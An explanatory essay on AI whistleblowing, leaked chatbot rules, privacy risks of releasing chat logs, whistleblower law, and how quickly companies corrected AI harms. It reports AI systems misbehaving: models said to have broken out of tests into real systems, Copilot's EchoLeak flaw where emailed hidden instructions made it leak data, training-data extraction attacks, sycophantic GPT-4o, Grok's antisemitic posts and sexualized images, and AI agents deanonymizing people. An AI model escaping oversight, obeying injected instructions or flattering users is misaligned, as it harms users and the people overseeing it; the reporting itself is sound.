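On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child.

Reuters had sent Meta questions earlier that month, and Meta deleted the passages at most 13 days later, before the story appeared. The prospect of publication was enough to prompt the deletion, much as a disclosure deadline can prompt a software company to fix a flaw.

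However, deleting a rule doesn't by itself change what a chatbot says. Meta admitted it had enforced its rules inconsistently and declined to give Reuters the revised rules. Two weeks later, it announced it was retraining its chatbots.

| What happened | Date | Days after the story |
|---|---|---|
| Meta deletes the passages on children | August 1–14, 2025 | None (before publication) |
| Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | August 15 | 1 |
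| 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | August 25 | 11 |
| Meta says it is training chatbots to avoid romance, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers | August 29 | 15 |
| Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies | September 11 | 28 |
| Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters | January 23, 2026 | 162 |

Meta's deletion and Hawley's inquiry were direct responses to the leak. Meta said it made the change after receiving the questions, and Hawley demanded the company's records about the leaked document. The later steps also had other causes. In late August 2025, for example, a California couple sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, which put pressure on chatbot companies generally.

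The leak also settled a point that outside testing had left open. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta restricted some of this behavior but dismissed the newspaper's tests as "manufactured", an objection it couldn't make to its own rulebook.

The document was unusually safe to publish because it contained rules and sample answers, but no real users' conversations or method of attack. In a companion story, Reuters published real chats involving Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man from New Jersey who died after a fall on his way to meet a woman who was in fact a Meta chatbot. His family supplied the chats and so made the decision about his privacy. When the stories appeared, Meta had not changed the rules that let chatbots flirt with adults such as Wongbandue or give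 them false information.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X, without releasing any documents, that he was resigning from Anthropic because it and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon had done research at the two companies for three years, the last four months at Anthropic, and gave up his equity when he left.

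His main factual claim was that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed that developers hold this kind of belief, so the evidence for that claim is good. But a resignation can't show whether the belief is correct. Readers had no test result or internal message to examine, and engineers had no particular flaw to fix. The warning also exposed nobody's private life and gave attackers nothing they could use.

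Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, most of them Democrats. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI. *‘AI could kill all humans’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) describes the reaction as broader than the one to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. It included Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a week after the posts, Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. But the Republican leaders who controlled the schedule showed little urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election.

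Sources differ on how much Coxon caused. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports a claim by people close to the negotiations that his resignation was the main motive for a safety bill by Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. But according to BNN Bloomberg, Thune was already saying in July that the bill had long been under way, so Coxon can't have started it, though he may well have given it momentum. He also spoke at a good moment, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. *After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations* (Gioino, 2026) sensibly describes the resignation as intensifying a fight that had already begun. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on the most advanced AI.

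Outside Congress, the speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify on October 5 alongside representatives of large AI companies, while the council considered a package of safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

### The charge of alarmism

Some critics suspect that such warnings are marketing, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and the accusation is rather implausible in his case because he gave up his equity.

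Others, including a senior House Democrat who spoke to Solender, think Coxon's prediction is wrong. The lawmaker added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, but still wanted Congress to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it.

On October 5, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complaining mainly about the effect on the public. He accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and cited Coxon and Hubinger. According to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026), Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to buy its shares while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He also objected that this "panic-inducing commentary" left out how AI could defend people against the same threats. Amodei had said that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed.

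Moreno's question about the shares is fair to ask of a company, but it doesn't make the warning false. If Anthropic's leaders do think the danger is serious, investors need to hear about it. A stronger criticism of Coxon is that officials can't check a warning this general or tell later whether anyone has dealt with it.

Insiders can be more specific without releasing private records. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he ties his concerns to the attack on Hugging Face and gives a forecast specific enough for people to dispute, a chance of about 50% that AI companies automate their own research by the end of 2028. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* is even more specific. It draws on the account of someone who used to read ChatGPT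 users' messages, and describes a tiny team that couldn't keep up with the disturbing ones. An outsider could check a claim about staffing, and a company could act on it, without anyone publishing a user's chat.

### Which disclosures brought quick changes

OpenAI made one of the quickest corrections, to a contract that required a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign it in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Vox revealed the terms on May 17 of that year, and within about a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce them.

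| Disclosure | What came out | Who received it first | Who filtered it | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen, 2021 | Thousands of pages of internal research and messages | SEC, Congress and one newspaper | Her lawyers and journalists | Children's Instagram paused |
| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Contract terms | One news outlet | Journalists | Company drops the terms |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | One internal rulebook | Reuters | Journalists | Passages on children deleted |
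| Coxon, 2026 | Personal testimony | Everyone on X | Coxon himself | Hearings and proposals |

The companies acted quickly when a leak concerned a single decision that was easy to reverse and hard to defend in public. Facebook lost very little by pausing an unreleased app, but changing how it ranked posts would have affected its main business, and the documents had much less effect there. The length of a leak seems to have mattered little, since a few paragraphs of Meta's rulebook had a faster effect than most of Haugen's archive. These are only four cases, though, and all are famous. Leaks that a company ignored are much harder to find, so these cases probably make leaking look more effective than it is.

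All three document leaks also went through people who could check the material before publication, whereas the Shadow Brokers dumped the NSA's tools online without any such review.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, with Korbak as METR's technical contact, and that Wang managed programs for the safety team.

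OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations. In an October 9 public statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company cited "a thorough investigation" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It has not publicly specified the violations.

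The researchers described the reasons differently in a four-page letter on October 8 and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. The letter says Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

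All three denied leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site that had published a September 1 story about security concerns with OpenAI's Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI may have authorized Korbak to talk to METR but still had rules about what he could send. Or he may have followed every rule and lost his job because METR's findings embarrassed the company. Only the investigation's records could show which, and OpenAI has kept them private. The company may owe its former employees some confidentiality about personnel matters, but that is a weaker argument for silence now that the researchers have openly discussed the reasons for their departures.

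The researchers also said that the dismissals, and the way people at OpenAI were talking about them, had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is plausible, though the researchers are not neutral judges and nobody has measured the effect. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid it, and is safest having as little as possible to do with outside evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing individuals by publishing what its staff may share with an evaluator and who has to approve it.

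Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can rarely establish the motive in such cases, so it matters a good deal which side the law requires to prove it.

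### What the law protects in December 2026

Haugen could take her evidence to the SEC because Facebook was a listed company. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies if their disclosure concerns fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. The Act doesn't protect disclosures to newspapers. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle paper. In September 2021 a Facebook executive gave senators a similarly limited assurance, saying the company wouldn't retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking to the Senate but not mentioning the *Journal*.

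Laws written for AI take much the same approach in the United States, while Europe allows more.

| Law | Who is protected | Disclosure to authorities | Disclosure to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Employees who handle the most serious risks; other employees only if they report a violation of law | Yes | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act (since August 2, 2026) | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers | Yes | Under certain conditions |
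| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, including Congress | No |

California's SB 53 bars developers of the largest models from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to deal with it. The text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) doesn't list journalists among the recipients. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. Other employees have protection only when they report a violation of the law itself, and the Institute for Law & AI considers the boundary between the two groups ambiguous. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*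 (2025) attributes the narrowing of the covered group to late amendments.

The subject matter is also narrow, because the risk must be of a single incident large enough to count as a catastrophe. An engineer at a companion chatbot company who found that the product encouraged self-harm in 3% of long conversations would probably not qualify, because the deaths would occur in separate incidents.

SB 53 does more for reports made inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), large developers must give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel and send directors a quarterly summary of the reports, excluding any director whom a report implicates. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. If a covered employee reports to the state instead, the report is exempt from public records requests,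 according to the law firm Sidley, so the public may never see it.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report a breach of EU law, either inside the company or to an authority. According to Koivula and Koch, it has explicitly covered the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer report securely to the AI Office. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to describe its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

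The directive also protects someone who goes to the press if an authority has received their report and taken no appropriate action in time, normally three months. It protects them too if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or is unlikely to work, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. An insider at the companion chatbot company could therefore make a good case for going straight to a newspaper, provided that the self-harm problem breached EU law.

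Even then, the directive shields people from liability only for disclosing information they reasonably believed was necessary to reveal the breach. Someone who published 4,000 private conversations when a failure rate and a few redacted examples would have been enough could lose that protection. The directive also doesn't excuse a separate crime, such as hacking into a system to get the files. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so a researcher employed in San Francisco may find it hard to rely on.

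The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would cover far more than SB 53. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or a manager. Employees who won a case would get their jobs back and double their lost pay, and a contract couldn't waive these rights. The bill's sponsors offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026, but it was still a proposal in December.

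Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but call it "entirely silent" on going public. They propose protecting public disclosure on conditions much like Europe's, with an exception for classified information. They also want Congress to drop the requirement that a company failed to respond properly. Otherwise an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response.

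An employee who goes to the press without legal protection isn't necessarily breaking the law, but the company may be free to fire them or sue them over a confidentiality agreement. Coxon's public posts to millions of people fell outside the protections of both SB 53 and the proposed federal law, even though he released no documents.

Neither text lists an outside evaluator as a protected recipient. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for what he told METR, and he had raised no separate concern with a manager or an official, he might have no claim under either text. METR's own staff would also have little protection, since they don't work for the developer or the government. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to anyone who has access to an unreleased AI system under a written agreement, which would cover the evaluators but not the employee who talks to them.

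## What does mass release do to the people in the records?

An insider who publishes users' conversations to prove a harm exposes people who had no say in the decision. Removing their names protects them much less than one might expect.

Identifying details are harder to remove from a chat log than from a hospital database, which keeps names and birth dates in their own columns, so someone can delete them and keep the diagnoses. In a chat log, those details are scattered through the text. People sign the letters they ask a chatbot to improve, paste in work emails, and mention their job while describing a symptom. They also write about bosses and relatives who never agreed to be in the records.

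A few details can identify a person even without a name. Suppose one of the 4,000 pharmacy chats that the contractor copied comes from a customer who teaches at a school, has twins and moved to town last year. She asks about her blood-pressure pills and adds that she has started drinking at night. The contractor deletes her name, but the chat mentions the local branch, which serves a town of 20,000 adults.

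| What a reader knows | Share of adults who fit | Expected number who fit everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | All | 20,000 |
| Teaches at a school | 1 in 200 | 100 |
| Has twins | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Moved there last year | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |

If the three facts are unrelated, there is only about a 10% chance that anyone else in town fits all three, so any parent at the school could recognize the teacher and learn about the drinking.

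### How much personal data released chats contain

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators offered free use of GPT models to people who agreed to share their chats, and ran an automatic tool to remove personal details before release. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) checked 5,000 of the English conversations with a second tool, which still found some kind of personal data in more than 70% of the queries. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that such tools aren't designed to catch. About half of the translation requests contained personal data, probably because people paste in whole letters and documents.

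The 70% figure overstates the danger, because the tool also flags company names and fictional characters. A free service that required no account may also have attracted people with something to hide. But automatic tools can miss personal information as well as flag harmless text. The team discarded the passport-number category because most of its flags were wrong, yet one of the flagged numbers was real.

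Tracing a person from such details used to take an investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI agent with internet access can do it from ordinary text, and concluded that being hard to find no longer protects people who write under a pseudonym.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how well removing names protects people from such agents. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, removed direct identifiers, and asked AI models to name each person. The best models correctly named about 48% of them. When the six strongest setups expressed high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so someone with a large leak could run every record through a model and keep only the confident answers. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organizations in a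 sample of the interviews the models had identified. At least one model still identified 85.3% of that sample.

These people are unusually easy to identify because they had already described themselves on public websites. The risk was lower for 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names. Wen and Li matched 43 of them (3.4%) to a person, though they had no list of true identities to check the matches against. Even at this lower rate, releasing the contractor's 4,000 chats would expose nearly 140 customers.

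Splitting up one person's conversations doesn't fully protect them either. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes a method for matching anonymized chats to other chats by the same author. In groups of roughly 500 to 1,500 WildChat users, the method correctly matched at least one conversation for up to 10% of users. Tools that reword the text made almost no difference. A match lets a reader combine a job mentioned in one chat with an illness mentioned in another, though it doesn't reveal the person's name.

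### The AOL search logs

In August 2006, the American internet company AOL released its users' searches for researchers to study. The file contained 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts over three months, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006).

AOL had replaced each account name with a number. It left in the words people typed, the exact times, and the websites they clicked on, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AOL Releases The Unfiltered Search Histories Of 657,000-Plus Users*. Each account kept the same number throughout, so a reader could collect everything one household had searched for.

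Within five days of AOL's release of search data, two reporters had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how they found her through her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people named Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular development. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes the passage in which she confirms that the searches were hers.

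Her records were misleading as well as private. They included a search for "numb fingers", but she often looked up her friends' medical problems. An employer or insurer reading the log could easily have decided that she was ill.

AOL took the file down about three days after posting it, before the article on Arnold appeared. By then other people had copies, and one website let anyone search them. *AOL search records 'research'*, a post on Adam Shostack's blog, reports 260 entries in the format of a US Social Security number. One of them also contained what looked like a person's full name, address, birth date and driver's license number. *Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters* (Geist, 2006) notes that the data was still online after Arnold had been named. Researchers were still using copies more than a decade later.

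### Chatbot conversations in search results

In 2025, search engines began listing chatbot conversations that many people thought they were sending to one friend. Pressing "share" put a copy of the conversation on its own web page, and search engines could find some of these pages.

According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT users had to choose to make a shared chat searchable, and they saw a warning. Many evidently didn't understand the warning. OpenAI withdrew the option around the beginning of August, calling it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). Early reports put the number of searchable conversations at about 4,500. Cox (2025) then reported in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* that one researcher had already copied almost 100,000, including discussions of confidential contracts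 and people's relationships.

OpenAI had nearly 50,000 of the pages removed from Google's results, but Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 complete conversations in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The archive's director said that the archive would probably exclude the conversations if OpenAI asked, but that OpenAI had not asked.

xAI did not warn users of its chatbot, Grok, that sharing a chat would publish it. Forbes (2025) reported in August that Google listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. A few of these endangered people other than the user. One that Fortune reviewed contained Grok's instructions for making an illegal drug.

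The problem recurred in July 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. Some of the shared chats reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*). The search that had revealed them soon stopped working, but many of the pages stayed online for anyone who had kept the link. Wallet owners can protect their money by moving it to a new wallet, but there is no equivalent fix for an exposed medical history.

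### Redaction and consent

Someone with proof of a harmful reply usually doesn't need to publish the user's half of the conversation. The contractor could quote the chatbot's advice to stop the pills and write only that "a customer with high blood pressure" had asked. The customer's job, children and drinking add nothing to the proof. Haugen's lawyers blacked out users' names before giving her documents to Congress, but with chats it is safer to start with nothing and add only the words the proof requires.

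Another method is to replace true details with plausible false ones. In Wen and Li's tests, this halved the models' average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. The method is poorly suited to evidence because a reader who discovers one invented detail may reasonably doubt the rest.

Any redaction makes evidence harder to check. Readers can't tell whether the missing lines would change the meaning, and an engineer may need those lines to reproduce the failure. A journalist or clinician who reads the full exchange in confidence can tell readers whether the cuts change the meaning. The engineer could use a session identifier to find the original in the company's logs.

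Consent allows a disclosure to include much more detail. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and quoted from them in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit they filed that August. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. The extracts showed how the conversations developed over months, which a test conversation can hardly do, without exposing any other user's account.

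However, the family chose the extracts, and OpenAI objected. In its November 2025 response, the company said the quotations needed more context and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, which spared the family further exposure but left the public unable to compare the two accounts. Both could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and also say something terrible.

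One family's records also can't show how often such conversations happen. Adam Raine couldn't consent, so his parents had to decide for him. Consenting made things harder for them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's lawyers asked for a list of everyone who had attended their son's memorial.

### Twenty million chats under a court order

A court can make a company hand over conversations without letting the public read them. The *New York Times* and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it repeats their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, with identifying details removed.

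OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample and offered instead to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce all of them, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls the government had recorded, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The lawyers and experts who received the chats had to keep them confidential.

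The first delivery showed how redaction can destroy evidence. In December 2025 OpenAI produced the logs with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*) and told OpenAI to redo the work quickly. OpenAI supplied a more readable version on January 22, a week before this stage of the case ended. The publishers complain that even this version blacked out some of their names and web addresses, which they needed to search for.

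OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates.

The publishers don't accept the sample as representative. In their motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or replaced about a tenth of the conversations originally chosen, and they ask the court to bar the company from relying on the sample. In March, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million older logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their main claims in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against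 New York Times*).

A court order can provide a very large sample, but the process is slow and open only to people who already have a lawsuit. Outsiders see the rates and have to rely on experts paid by the two sides. Confidentiality terms usually limit use of the records to the case, so a lawyer who found a chat encouraging self-harm while looking for copied articles probably couldn't publish it.

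Vetted researchers who study company data inside a secure system can examine broader questions than a lawsuit allows. As with a lawsuit, though, their findings are limited as proof because others can't check them without the same access.

### What OpenAI's distress figures leave out

For users, aggregate statistics are the safest evidence to release. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The 0.07% amounted to about 560,000 people, and publishing the figure identified none of them.

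OpenAI reported that an updated model responded as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. It also estimated that unsatisfactory replies to such conversations in real use had fallen by 65%. It didn't give the starting rate, so outsiders couldn't work out how many bad replies remained. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the first would leave ten times as many people with a bad answer.

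The definition of a bad reply is also uncertain. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at the company, complained in the *New York Times* that it had published no earlier rates of distress for comparison. OpenAI could fix most of these problems without releasing any chats, by publishing those earlier rates and its grading rules and letting an outside clinician regrade a random sample.

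### Is privacy just an excuse?

Companies have an obvious interest in citing privacy when someone asks for damaging records. Facebook cited users' privacy when it shut out the researchers behind Ad Observer, although the people who hadn't consented were advertisers. The News Plaintiffs make a similar accusation against OpenAI. They say that by June 2023 it had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details already removed, and that it later cited privacy to resist handing them over. OpenAI says the plaintiffs had been able to inspect this set since April 2025. The plaintiffs reply that, if so, OpenAI had buried it among other data.

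Judge Wang gave the accusation some support, noting that OpenAI had either changed its mind about producing the 20 million logs or never meant to produce them, and that neither possibility looked good for the company.

Still, a self-interested company can make a correct argument. Thelma Arnold would have been just as exposed if AOL had been hiding something. The privacy interest belongs to the users, so a company's bad faith doesn't justify a leaker in ignoring it.

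Readers can better judge the company's sincerity by whether it accepts any arrangement that protects users while letting someone else look for the harm. Privacy is a good reason to refuse to post 4,000 chats online, but a poor reason to stop an independent clinician from reading 200 of them in a locked room and publishing a count. OpenAI's offer to search the 20 million logs itself would have protected users better than the judge's order did, but it would have let a defendant choose the evidence against itself. A neutral expert could have run the same search and given both sides only the matching conversations.

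## How quickly were AI harms corrected, channel by channel?

A private report protects the people in the records, but it helps users only if someone acts on it. The best-known AI cases suggest that companies act much faster on public complaints, although those cases involved very different problems. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT within days, while Microsoft took months to fix security flaws that researchers had reported privately.

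### Public complaints

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company spent the weekend watching user feedback and its own data, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The Decoder (2025) reported that by Tuesday, April 29, free users had the old version back and paying users were due to get it later that day. The correction took two to five days, depending on when the complaints reached OpenAI.

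Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. If the testers' remarks count as notice, the correction time is longer, but OpenAI hasn't said when they were made. The restored version may also have flattered users, since staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI's account includes no rate of flattery for either version.

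xAI reacted even faster on July 8, 2025, when its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on X. The company was already removing posts that evening, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It also froze Grok's public account, though people could still chat with Grok privately (Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). The company's apology, which iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. So the correction came less than a day after the first complaint.

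It is unclear how much xAI fixed. xAI said in its apology that the faulty code was separate from the language model. If so, removing the update removed the cause. But on the same day, Elon Musk wrote that several hours of work on Grok's instructions had not solved the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted by Maginative). *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists four Grok incidents up to that week. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors added Holocaust-denying posts by Grok to an existing investigation of X.

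The third public case went worse. From late December 2025, people on X asked Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported on January 9 that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of these images an hour. By then X had limited image generation to paying subscribers, but TechSpot reported that anyone could still use the separate Grok app.

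On January 14, X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing real people into revealing clothing (DW). The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the block wasn't working yet, and TechSpot cited reports that it was easy to get around. The date of the first complaint is uncertain, but users were joking about the trend by January 4, so X had at least 10 days' notice before it announced the block. The harm evidently continued afterwards.

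Publicity probably also drew imitators. Most of the exposure came from Grok's public replies, but people who condemned or joked about the images also let others know that Grok would make them. Limiting the feature to subscribers took many of the images out of the public feed, which may have reduced imitation. It did much less to protect the people in the photographs, since the app could still produce the same images privately.

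The January block also cannot be attributed to publicity alone. California's attorney general had opened an investigation and several countries had taken action, according to The Express Tribune's *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (2026).

### Private reports

On July 11, 2023, a researcher working on an unrelated paper noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely when a prompt repeated a word. By July 31 the research team understood that the model was reproducing text from its training data, including real people's contact details. The team told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, after the standard 90-day disclosure period. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports extracting more than 10,000 training examples for about $200.

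404 Media tried the method in ChatGPT and got a refusal, so OpenAI had apparently blocked it by the time the team published. The correction therefore took at most about 90 days and perhaps far fewer; OpenAI never announced when it added the filter. But The Decoder could still use the method on a version of the model that Microsoft hosted. Keeping the method confidential also gave less protection than it seemed to, because several other people had noticed the same odd behavior in early August 2023, and at least one had posted about it, without realizing that the text came from the training data.

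The researchers' blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, warns that blocking one attack doesn't fix the underlying weakness, which is that the model has memorized its training data. Two Dropbox employees soon found a variation that got past the filter and reported it privately on January 24, 2024. OpenAI had blocked that too by January 29 (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024, *Bye Bye Bye*). *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later described two separate attacks that recover training data.

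Microsoft was much slower to fix EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its Office programs. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions, and Copilot would later send the attacker confidential data without the recipient clicking anything. The security company Aim found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, discovered related problems in May, and finished the repair on its own servers that month. Aim published on June 11. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw.

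The sources give only the months in which the flaw was reported and corrected, so the correction took between 90 and 150 days. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives five months, which better matches the time until publication. Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that this was very slow. He thought one reason was that the vulnerability was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

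Microsoft has been about as slow to fix similar flaws before and since, so novelty can't be the whole explanation. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw that let a malicious email make Copilot leak data, though the victim had to click a link. A researcher reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Another flaw, Reprompt, took from August 2025 to January 2026 to fix (The Next Web).

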